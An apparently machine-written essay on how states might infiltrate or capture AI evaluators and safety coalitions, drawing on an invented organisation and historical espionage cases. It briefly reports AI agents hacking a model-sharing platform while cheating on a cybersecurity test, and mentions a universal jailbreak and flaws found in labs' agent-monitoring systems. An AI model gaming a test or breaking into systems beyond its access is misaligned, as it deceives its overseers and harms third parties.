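# State infiltration and capture of AI oversight bodies and safety coalitions

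## What AI oversight bodies hold, and why a state would want influence over them

An AI oversight body is an outside organisation that inspects, tests or reviews AI developers or their systems. Governments run some of these bodies, and private groups, mostly non-profits, run others. Civil-society organisations and individuals also form safety coalitions to campaign for safer AI. Nearly all of this activity concerns frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) that build the most capable models.

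States have tried to gain hidden influence over inspectors and campaigners. Most of the documented cases come from arms inspection, cryptography and the Cold War peace movement. There is much less public evidence for AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests models from several large American developers, disclosed two attacks on its systems and attributed neither to a state. The reasons for concern are therefore mainly what AI oversight bodies hold and what states have done to similar organisations in other fields.

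### Infiltration, capture, fronts and amplification

Infiltration means placing or recruiting a person inside an organisation who secretly serves an outside state. Northmere, an invented example, is a non-profit with forty staff that tests unreleased models for two American developers and publishes its findings. The infiltrator there might be an engineer who copies test results for a foreign intelligence service. Everyone else may do honest work, and the published findings may be entirely correct.

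State capture describes the whole organisation: its decisions serve a state's interest instead of its mandate, with or without secret agents. Suppose a foreign ministry's grant pays half of Northmere's wages, and the director, who has never met a spy, keeps putting off tests of that country's models. Nobody has infiltrated Northmere, yet a state has captured it. (Political economists use the same phrase for the reverse, private interests that bend a government to their ends.)

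A front organisation presents itself as independent while a hidden sponsor founds, funds or directs it. Northmere would be a front if the ministry had secretly set it up. In amplification, a state spreads a message that an organisation already holds, without directing or funding the organisation. This would happen if Northmere published an honest and damaging report on an American model, and a foreign state's broadcasters and fake accounts pushed it to millions of readers. The distinction is important to the 2026 allegations about opposition to data centres.

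Plenty of foreign influence is none of these things. If a diplomat writes to Northmere on embassy paper asking it to drop a test, that is lobbying, and Northmere can publish the letter. Another example of open diplomacy is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025 as its self-described counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that the association's main function was to represent China in international conversations, and that its leading figures included a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They judged its claim to government backing credible, though the exact relationship was unclear. A foreign institute that meets the association knows roughly whom it is dealing with, whereas a front organisation would hide this.

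Capture by the regulated companies is a more familiar worry than capture by a foreign state. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It draws on earlier research into "structural capture", in which people who depend on a company's models and computers feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, even when nobody censors them. Northmere could soften a report to keep its access.

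### Who checks frontier developers at the end of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) are government bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They depend largely on developers' cooperation for access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had worked with both bodies and with private testers, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model.

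The EU AI Office has a stronger legal basis. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to restrict or withdraw it, with fines for refusing. The Office's technical role in international testing has been more limited. Adan and colleagues classified the roles of ten institutes in three joint exercises, and they use the AI Office as their example of a body that ran tests others had designed. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, with no record of running a model. A state with a sympathetic insider at one of these institutes could therefore gain some influence over the test questions without having access to a model.

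Private evaluators are small compared with the companies they examine, but they have grown quickly. METR reports in its *Updates* that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Apollo Research and Transluce do related work.

The position of independent evaluators changed in the autumn. In July OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

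The two companies have since delivered different things. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but it cannot veto findings. Other partners get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator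 that Anthropic named, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how narrow the assignments are: Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to work on OpenAI's alignment tests. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports one outside researcher's complaint that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak with employees whom it has not approved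 in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessment team.

Critics see these controls as a form of company capture, with some reason. But approving every assessor and limiting every conversation also hinders a foreign agent on the team, and the employee-like access that critics want would make such an agent more valuable. Anthropic's test of independence requires that assessors have no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. This test addresses the company's influence but not a foreign state's, so a foreign agent could pass it.

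The last two groups are auditors and campaign coalitions. New US state laws require developers to hire auditors or provide for the state to register them, and these laws set their own rules on auditor independence. Campaign coalitions scrutinise the companies from outside. Not For Private Gain (2026), for example, examines OpenAI's restructuring and its handling of the Hugging Face attack.

| Body | Sight of unreleased models | Say over a release |
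|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | Largely by agreement with developers | Advice, with government weight |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand access | Can seek restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |
| Private evaluators | By agreement, often with several developers | Advice and publication |
| Embedded teams | Deepest, within one developer and an agreed scope | Advice; rights to publish vary |
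| Auditors under state laws | Depends on the law | An official finding |
| Campaign coalitions | None as a rule | Indirect, through courts, legislators and the press |

### What a state could want from them

METR, a private evaluator, has published an unusually detailed list of the data it keeps, sorted into four classes. The least sensitive class is what METR has already published, and the second is material from public models. The third covers outputs of private models and the keys to models that are unreleased or lack their normal safeguards. The most sensitive class includes information on architectures and training, release dates and internal incidents. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single study, which is broader access than all but a few people outside those companies have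 probably had.

One recruit at METR would still see only part of the information METR holds. Under the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) describes, only researchers on a given evaluation can view the model's output, and staff refer to the model by an animal codename. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the team inside Anthropic.

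Two attacks on METR in 2026 show that outsiders already want some of what oversight bodies hold. In March someone stole a key to public models and used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May hackers probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. METR had a tip that they appeared to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. Around the same time, a flaw in a public website exposed some sensitive model data, though METR believes the attackers never found it. METR wrote this account itself and showed it to AI companies before publication, so it is not a neutral audit, but it is more credible because it is fairly embarrassing to METR.

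Knowledge of unpatched weaknesses may be worth more to an attacker than a look at the model. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the model's safeguards across the board. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem but the institute could not verify the final version. Until the problem was fixed, anyone with the institute's notes could have used the jailbreak. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time testing the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Testers may also receive more dangerous versions of a model than the public does. OpenAI (2026) says that some cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards to measure the underlying capability.

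Government institutes also have classified knowledge that private groups mostly lack. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack data or expertise. An agent in such an institute could learn which threats worry a government, in addition to details of a company's systems.

AI oversight bodies have less power to pass, delay or block a release than their name suggests. Their evaluations inform a cycle of testing and repair, but the developer then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without the UK institute having checked the final safeguards. Only bodies with statutory powers can do much more than object, and several of those powers are new.

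The other bodies have credibility instead. A favourable METR review is worth having because METR also publishes unfavourable ones. For example, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers do supply access and computing credits.

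### Four aims, four likely targets

A state may want to steal, to obtain a false pass, to obstruct a rival or to discredit the checker.

A state that wants to steal information has reason to target private evaluators and embedded teams, which see a great deal and lack a government department's security apparatus. The developer is surely the better target for model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, since METR lists only outputs, keys and knowledge among what it holds. But an evaluator can offer a view across companies of what the next models can do, when they will ship and where they are weak. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers worry about embedded staff taking secrets to competitors, and that the measures under discussion include company observers and a ban on working inside two developers at once. Either measure would also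 hinder a state's agent.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. A company can find it hard to tell candour with an evaluator from a leak, and an agent posing as an evaluator would benefit from that confusion.

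A state that wants a false pass to get its own developer's model admitted to a foreign market would target the EU AI Office or an accredited evaluator (a tester whose findings count officially because an authority has recognised it). A favourable finding from Northmere would not directly help. Obtaining a false pass is also harder than theft, because someone has to change or suppress a result that colleagues could reproduce. A state might instead want a rival's model to ship with a vulnerability. For that, an evaluator only has to withhold a finding, and the public institutes become the likelier targets. If the UK team had not disclosed its jailbreak, OpenAI might have launched GPT-5.5 with the weakness unfixed.

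A state can obstruct a rival's AI development through pressure on legislators, courts and local authorities, without obtaining an oversight body's secrets or influencing its findings. Campaign coalitions are a natural target because they apply this kind of pressure, are open to newcomers by design and are usually short of money. But sincere campaigners already want slower development, so a state that supports them may change very little about what they do. This also makes foreign influence hard to investigate, because a delay that suits a foreign government is not evidence that the government caused it.

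Discrediting an evaluator works best against the one others trust most, at present probably the UK institute or METR. Both depend heavily on access that developers choose to grant. Developers could quickly withdraw it over a proven tie to a foreign intelligence service, and a false accusation might do much of the same damage. This aim conflicts with theft, because a thief needs the evaluator to stay trusted, but a state need not choose between them at the outset. If investigators caught Northmere's engineer after two years of secret copying, readers would start to doubt every report Northmere had issued in that time, including those he had never touched.

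## False identities and recruited insiders

An intelligence service could get an agent like Northmere's engineer by giving one of its own officers a false identity and having him apply for the job, or by trying to recruit an engineer who already worked there. Governments also lend staff openly to international bodies, but then the employer knows whom they answer to. Courts and security services have published enough about both covert methods to compare them.

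### The Cherkasov case

In June 2022 the Dutch intelligence service, AIVD (2022), named Sergey Cherkasov as an officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. He had been about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, posing as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira. Intelligence services use the term "illegal" for an officer who lives abroad under an invented nationality and has no visible tie to the state that sent him.

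The fullest account of Cherkasov's preparation is an FBI agent's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*, filed in March 2023. The agent only had to show probable cause, so the affidavit's claims are allegations, though many rest on Brazilian government records and files that police found on Cherkasov's drives.

Someone obtained a Brazilian birth certificate for Ferreira, Cherkasov's false identity, in October 2009. It listed a real Brazilian woman as the mother. She died the following March, and a close relative later told investigators that she knew of no child. Cherkasov first entered Brazil on his Russian passport in June 2010 and had Brazilian identity documents by the end of September. From then on he could show an employer genuine papers, although he had obtained them by fraud. He also kept a five-page summary of his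 invented childhood, which included a dislike of fish that he blamed on the smell of a nearby port.

He spent much of the next decade building a career. A travel agent who later worked for the Russian consulate vouched for him in university applications and sent him more than $21,000 between 2016 and 2019. In 2018 he began a master's degree at a university in Washington, where he spent over $119,500 on tuition and other expenses. He wrote in his admission essay that he had lost his parents in early childhood, but according to Brazilian records the man he claimed as his father died in 2019, the year after the university admitted him. An admissions office would have had little reason to check whether the father was still alive.

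From January 2020 Cherkasov applied for jobs at the United Nations, the International Criminal Court, American think tanks, banks, universities, a media outlet and the US government, and at companies for posts that required a security clearance. The GRU seems to have built a candidate who would look plausible at many institutions and then taken the opening that came up. An organization that evaluates AI and has a policy team could easily have been on a list like that.

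Cherkasov was also collecting information long before he had a post. On a university trip to Israel in January 2020, he gathered the names of embassy staff and experts for a man the FBI agent believes was his handler. In late 2021 he drafted reports on what American specialists thought of Russia's military build-up near Ukraine. One professor he cited as a source told the FBI that he had not knowingly spoken to Cherkasov since Cherkasov graduated. The agent guesses that Cherkasov had joined one of the professor's online discussions. If so, he was telling his superiors he had more access than he did, and some of what he sent them came from conversations that a former student could join.

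In March 2022 he wrote to his handlers that he had "Passed the security checks of ICC" and had a six-month unpaid post as a junior analyst. The court was then investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and Georgia. AIVD thought he could have gathered intelligence there, recruited sources and arranged access to the court's digital systems, and might also have influenced criminal proceedings. Influencing proceedings seems the least likely of these for an unpaid analyst on a short contract. His access to colleagues and computers was probably the greater danger, and an intern at an AI evaluator might have the same access.

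AIVD stopped him by reporting him to the Dutch immigration service, which refused him entry on 1 April and sent him back to Brazil on the first flight. Brazilian police arrested him when he returned. The US complaint does not explain what tipped off the Dutch, CBS News notes. European Pravda's *Washington indicts Russian spy posing himself as Brazilian citizen* (2023) attributes the tip to the FBI, citing the Washington Post. If his message to his handlers was accurate, the court's own checks had cleared him. AIVD's chief, Erik Akerboom, called the capture of an officer of such calibre rare, according to Dutch News' *Dutch uncover Russian spy, trying to work for the International Criminal Court* (2022).

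The court could probably have done little differently on its own. Brazilian investigators found that the hospital named as Ferreira's birthplace no longer existed, and that the photograph on a driving licence in his name showed someone else, but they were police with access to state records and a specific suspect. An employer in The Hague had a valid passport and a good degree to judge him by. Extra suspicion of Russian applicants would not have helped either because, as AIVD explains, illegals pose as other nationalities to reach information that a Russian could not.

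The court proceedings have dealt more with forged papers than with spying. In July 2022 a Brazilian court convicted Cherkasov of fraud and sentenced him to 15 years. A federal court in São Paulo reduced the sentence the next year (The Brazilian Report, 2023), to five years according to Veja's *A cobrança de Fux ao governo sobre situação do espião russo*. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced charges of acting as a foreign agent and of visa, bank and wire fraud in *Russian National “Illegal” Charged with Acting as Agent* (2023). He has not been tried on those charges because Brazil kept him.

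Russia also asked for him, saying he was a drug trafficker. The FBI agent believed this was a pretext for getting him home. In 2023 Brazil's Supreme Court approved his transfer to Russia on condition that he first serve his sentence. The Insider reports that the justice ministry rejected the American request because Russia's had come earlier. Eckel reports in *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent in US* that Brazil ordered his expulsion in July 2026. A Supreme Court judge later gave the ministry ten days to report its progress in handing him over.

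### Recruiting people who already have access

Cherkasov told his handlers about a source he was cultivating in Brazil, a woman whose job included certifying documents. He had met her more than 30 times and given her a $400 necklace, and he said she helped because she was religious and liked helping people. She may not have known whom she was helping. An intelligence service can cultivate someone inside an oversight body just as patiently, without the decade of preparation that a false identity like his required.

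On 18 November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament that Chinese intelligence officers were trying to recruit people with access to sensitive information about the British state. According to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*, MI5 named two online profiles, which it believed belonged to real headhunters working for those officers. SecurityWeek reports that the Speaker of the House of Commons wrote to members that the recruiters were using LinkedIn "to conduct outreach at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication", according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*.

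In the approaches Firstpost describes, a recruiter offers freelance work writing "geopolitical reports" for a company in China that may not exist. The officers behind the offer want "non-public" and "insider" insights from the beginning, and also want to learn whom the writer knows. One of the two recruiters said she represented a Chinese battery company and offered James Price, a former Conservative special adviser, a part-time job as a "think tank expert".

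The early stages are hard to distinguish from ordinary consulting. A recruiter might ask Northmere's engineer for a short paid overview of how evaluators test models for cyber risk. He could write it from published papers without breaking any rule, and AI researchers get plenty of honest offers like it. The recruiter might next ask which developers are likely to need testing in the spring, and by then the engineer has a friendly client and expects the money.

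In Hansard's *China Espionage* (2025), the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told MPs that economists, think-tank employees and geopolitical consultants had been approached, as well as politicians. He added that China has a low threshold for what information it considers valuable and combines pieces of it into a wider picture. This weakens the protection an evaluator gets from dividing up its secrets. METR's codenames keep most of its staff from knowing which model a colleague is testing, but a recruiter with several contacts there might work it out from what they say about travel plans and hiring.

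Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. He had set up a sham consultancy under the name of a real American firm, and its job advertisements drew more than 400 CVs. By his account, about 90% came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to Chinese intelligence.

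Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer turned consultant, heard from a recruiter on LinkedIn in February 2017. The recruiter put him in touch with a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank, and within about three months Mallory had sent the man classified material. Mallory received $25,000 in total. Customs officers in Chicago found undeclared cash in his luggage that April. In 2019, a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

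Mallory had left government years before anyone approached him. Former staff of AI evaluators deserve similar attention. Someone who leaves Northmere in June may still know about an unpatched jailbreak in July, and no longer has a manager who would notice a strange new client.

### Remote workers under stolen names

A false identity can take less time to establish if nobody meets the applicant. North Korea has used the names of real Americans to place IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for the state. In July 2025 a federal judge in Washington sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping them. Prosecutors said the scheme deceived more than 300 US companies, used 68 stolen identities and brought in over $17 million. The employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so that the workers appeared to be in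 the United States.

The employers relied on standard background checks, which can confirm that a named person exists and has a clean record, but not that the person on the video call is that person. The victims included a major television network and an aerospace manufacturer, so large organisations are vulnerable too. The same workers also tried to get jobs at US government agencies and generally failed, which suggests that stricter checks work.

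The figure of 300 counts only the companies that the workers got into, not those that turned them away, so it gives no failure rate. The workers were also after wages, and nothing in the case suggests that they were looking for oversight bodies. But a small evaluator or charity that recruits across borders may rely on the same video calls and emailed documents. An impostor who joined Northmere for the salary could still see its test results and pass them on if his government asked.

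Meeting every new employee in person and checking an original identity document would probably stop most impostors of this kind. It would not have stopped Cherkasov, who could have presented a real Brazilian passport.

### What the routes cost and how they failed

| Route and case | Known cost | Time to gain access | Access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer under a false identity (Cherkasov) | Over $146,000 for university and US rent alone | Over 12 years from the birth certificate | A junior post, with colleagues and internal systems | Intelligence services, after the employer's checks |
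| Recruited insider (Mallory) | $25,000 in payments | About three months | Whatever the recruit already knew or held | A customs search |
| Remote worker under a stolen name (Chapman's scheme) | Employers paid the wages | One hiring process | An employee's remote access | A criminal investigation |

Recruiting an insider looks like the most serious of these risks for an AI evaluator. It is cheap and quick, and the recruit has already passed whatever checks the organisation runs. It also suits a field where the useful information changes every few months. A service that in 2014 began training an officer to live under a false identity could not have known that METR would exist, though a service with a well-qualified officer ready could try to place him there today.

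Recruitment is risky for the state, however, because anyone it approaches can refuse and report the attempt, and outreach at scale creates many such chances. An illegal is slower and much more expensive, but does not need persuading. This comparison rests on one case for each route, and all of them eventually failed. Undiscovered operations may have cost less or reached further.

### Agents inside AI oversight bodies

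None of these cases involves an AI oversight body or a safety coalition, but that would be little reassurance even if no such case had ever become public.

One reason is that security services miss people. AIVD says that illegals often remain undetected, even though it had every incentive to present its work favourably. Services also choose when to publish. The Dutch turned Cherkasov away at the start of April 2022 but named him only in mid-June. Many investigations never become public. *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (Jarvis, 2026) repeats MI5's figure that the number of people under investigation over state threats rose by 35% in a year. That category includes more than spying, and few of those people's names are public.

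Even cases that reach court can end without establishing whether the accused were spies. Hansard's *Official Secrets Act and Espionage* (2025) records ministers' frustration at the collapse of a British prosecution of two men under the Official Secrets Act. A count of convictions omits this case, though the collapse does not show that the men were spies. Arrests are also inconclusive. Hansard's *China* reports that police arrested three men in 2026 on suspicion of assisting a foreign intelligence service, and that prosecutors would decide whether to take the matter further.

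AI oversight bodies are also new. Britain founded its AI institute in 2023. If a foreign service had begun building a false identity that year and taken as long as the GRU did with Cherkasov, its officer would arrive in about 2035. The service could have recruited an insider or placed a remote impostor much sooner, but a small non-profit has no counterintelligence staff to notice either. If it found an agent, it would have a strong reason to dismiss him quietly, since developers might withdraw access to their models. METR published an account of attacks on its systems, which shows that some evaluators will disclose embarrassing news, but those attackers were outsiders, and admitting to having employed a spy would be harder.

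The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that AI oversight bodies are free of state agents. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that at least one body employs an agent, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard by now if one did. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 20% to about 18%. Someone who started at 2% would end at about 1.8%. The two would still disagree almost as much as before, and they would have to argue about what evaluators hold and how often states have targeted similar bodies. The lack of cases also can't be cited as a sign that agents are well hidden.

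## Staff, nominees and pressure from member states

An international body usually gets its staff, leaders and money from the states it deals with, so a government that wants influence there can put forward one of its own officials under his real name. His colleagues will know which country he comes from, but they may not know whether he still takes orders from it.

Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, staff of the Secretariat, the UN's civil service, "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise not to try to influence them. This rule is harder to keep under secondment, in which a government lends its own employee to another organisation and usually keeps paying the salary. The employee expects to return eventually to a career that the government controls.

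### Soviet officials at the UN

The UN and its agencies employed 773 Soviet citizens in 1984, including 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) estimated that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. Senator William Roth gave the estimate as 200 spies among 800 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985).

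American intelligence agencies drafted the committee's report during the Cold War, and the report does not explain how they arrived at a quarter. The figure is best read as an adversary's informed estimate. But the argument does not depend much on it, because the report also says that every Soviet employee had to help the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, when asked. If that is right, the KGB could use even a Soviet translator who had never trained as a spy.

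The Soviet government selected its citizens for UN jobs instead of letting them apply themselves. The Foreign Ministry put names forward, the KGB wrote fictitious backgrounds for its own officers, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved every candidate. The KGB also ran the UN's information office in Moscow, which handled the applications. Once abroad, Soviet staff took instructions from the Soviet mission, the country's embassy to the UN, which also appraised their work. They had to report every contact with a foreigner, so they avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops, where colleagues might see them.

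The UN paid these Soviet officials, mostly with other countries' money. Each handed his whole salary to a clerk at the Soviet mission and got back what a diplomat of his rank earned, plus 10%. The committee estimated that the Soviet government made about $20 million a year this way. According to the report, the practice began in the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that recent graduates at international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars.

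Soviet officials also used the UN's hiring rules to their advantage. The UN tried to balance nationalities, so Moscow kept a claim on the posts it wanted most by staying under-represented. Moscow put forward an outstanding candidate to run the UN's main library, and the committee says it falsified a CV when it had nobody suitable. Gely Dneprovsky, the Soviet head of personnel in Geneva, hired allies on temporary contracts without approval from New York. They could then apply for permanent posts as internal candidates. When one KGB agent went home on a year's leave, a Spanish manual labourer filled his senior political post.

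The Soviet government's gains from these posts were mostly modest. Its diplomats saw other delegations' speeches early because the Soviets controlled the office that prepared them for interpreters. Soviet staff could shape the papers that delegations would later negotiate over, though a 1983 paper comparing Soviet and Western aid was so slanted that the United States protested. Personnel files were probably more valuable, since they showed which employees had money troubles or grievances. UN posts also gave intelligence officers good cover. In 1973 Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer working as a UN librarian, met a civilian employee of the US military at a librarians' conference. They exchanged unclassified documents for a year before Andreyev offered money for classified ones.

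The report describes how Soviet staff at the IAEA got legitimate access to Western equipment, software and databases, and could see into other countries' nuclear programmes. It gives no example of a Soviet official distorting an inspection, and it notes that both sides wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. An official on loan to an AI institute could likewise run every test honestly while passing on what he learned about the models.

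The American response dealt mainly with spying outside the office. Congress extended diplomats' travel limits to Secretariat officials from the Soviet bloc, and the State Department ordered the Soviet mission to shrink from 275 people to 170, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*. The UN considered travel limits on its staff a breach of a 1947 agreement with the United States. Neither measure changed who gave Soviet officials their orders. The UN was responsible for enforcing Article 100, but the committee found that it had made no comprehensive effort to do so. The secretary-general had blocked some Soviet appointments, but he also needed Soviet support for his diplomacy.

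### UNSCOM and its backers

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in Iraq in 1991, after the Gulf War. Its job was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Many people expected it to finish within about a year, and the Security Council gave it no formal budget.

UNSCOM therefore borrowed what it needed from governments. The fullest account is *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Almost all of UNSCOM's staff were on secondment, and their governments paid them. Governments also provided helicopters and satellite images, along with interpretations of the images. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours.

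Money was one reason UNSCOM borrowed staff from governments. Another was that few people have ever produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and nearly all of them come from a handful of states. Borrowing was also quick, and UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months. In the early years, many governments sent their best experts. A new AI inspectorate would face a similar choice, since few people outside the frontier developers and a few governments have tested the most capable models.

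The dependence became a scandal in 1999, when the American press reported two separate eavesdropping operations.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about one eavesdropping operation, code-named Shake the Tree. Iraqi security units directed the hiding of weapons material over coded radio, and inspectors listened in with commercial scanners. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, wrote on 6 January that these intercepts had also served American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government, and that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had seen convincing evidence of this. Annan's spokesman rejected that account of what Annan believed the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999).

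American officials confirmed that the United States had installed interception equipment in Iraq, and said that UNSCOM had asked for it. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, received the intelligence relevant to disarmament, and Washington kept the rest. The units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so what Washington kept included information about his personal security. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that the officials called this information a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied any joint effort to overthrow him.

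People who had worked at UNSCOM disagreed about who controlled the listening system. Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, said UN inspectors ran it. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said this was true until March 1998, when the United States pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping and took over. In Ritter's account, reposted by Global Policy Forum, the equipment was largely automatic by that July and the Americans were listening from elsewhere.

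The second operation, which Gellman described on 2 March, is more serious because UNSCOM had not agreed to it. UNSCOM had placed video cameras at Iraqi weapons plants and laboratories, eventually at more than 300 sites. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes for three years, then in March 1996 began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Microwaves travel in a narrow beam between hilltops and are hard to intercept from the air, so a well-placed relay station was very useful for listening in. The intercepted traffic was of no use to UNSCOM, and one inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in how Iraq rotated its troops.

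American officials told Gellman that they had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. They had considered the danger of discrediting arms inspection and thought discovery unlikely. The CIA told Duelfer, according to his sources, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way, but nobody told Ekeus or Butler. (Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.)

James Moore, a US Air Force colonel who was UNSCOM's director of operations, did object, and he clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer over how little the engineer disclosed. Washington eventually recalled Moore. Gellman does not establish that the quarrel was the reason, but a home government can recall a seconded official who asks awkward questions, and the inspectorate cannot prevent it.

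The evidence for the hidden antennas is good but incomplete. Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and classified documents. In January a senior official told reporters that no one on the UN teams was an American agent. In March, spokesmen at four agencies declined to repeat any such denial, and CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who said only that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have noticed an extra antenna. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation. Butler reportedly said in private that he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers" if it was true.

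UNSCOM's technical staff had earlier picked up short bursts of radio from the ground when U-2s flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were running an interception post from the UN building. British intelligence intercepted his message and in May 1997 asked its American counterpart for an explanation, but did not get one. UNSCOM's chairmen say they knew nothing about the operation, but Iran and Britain both had reason to suspect it almost two years before the press reported it.

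The state accused of infiltrating UNSCOM was one of its strongest supporters and wanted Iraq disarmed as much as the inspectors did. UNSCOM designed its security to keep Iraq out. A member state helped provide its encryption, and UNMOVIC records that protection from countries with the most sophisticated code-breakers was not so essential. This was sensible, since Iraq was moving material ahead of inspections and the UN's own encryption system would have been expensive, but it left the inspectors with no defence against friendly governments. Northmere's staff would have the same problem if it accepted a free secure server from a friendly government. They could check the server for signs of Russian or Chinese intrusion, but they would have to trust the government that built it not to access its contents.

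Inspections had already ended when the reports appeared. Iraq stopped them in August 1998 and stopped monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. But Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and after March 1999 it was much harder to argue that UNSCOM should go back.

### How UNMOVIC changed the rules

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC by adopting Resolution 1284. The vote was 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). The resolution required staff "who would be regarded as international civil servants subject to Article 100" (UN Security Council, *UN Resolution 1284*, published by the Arms Control Association).

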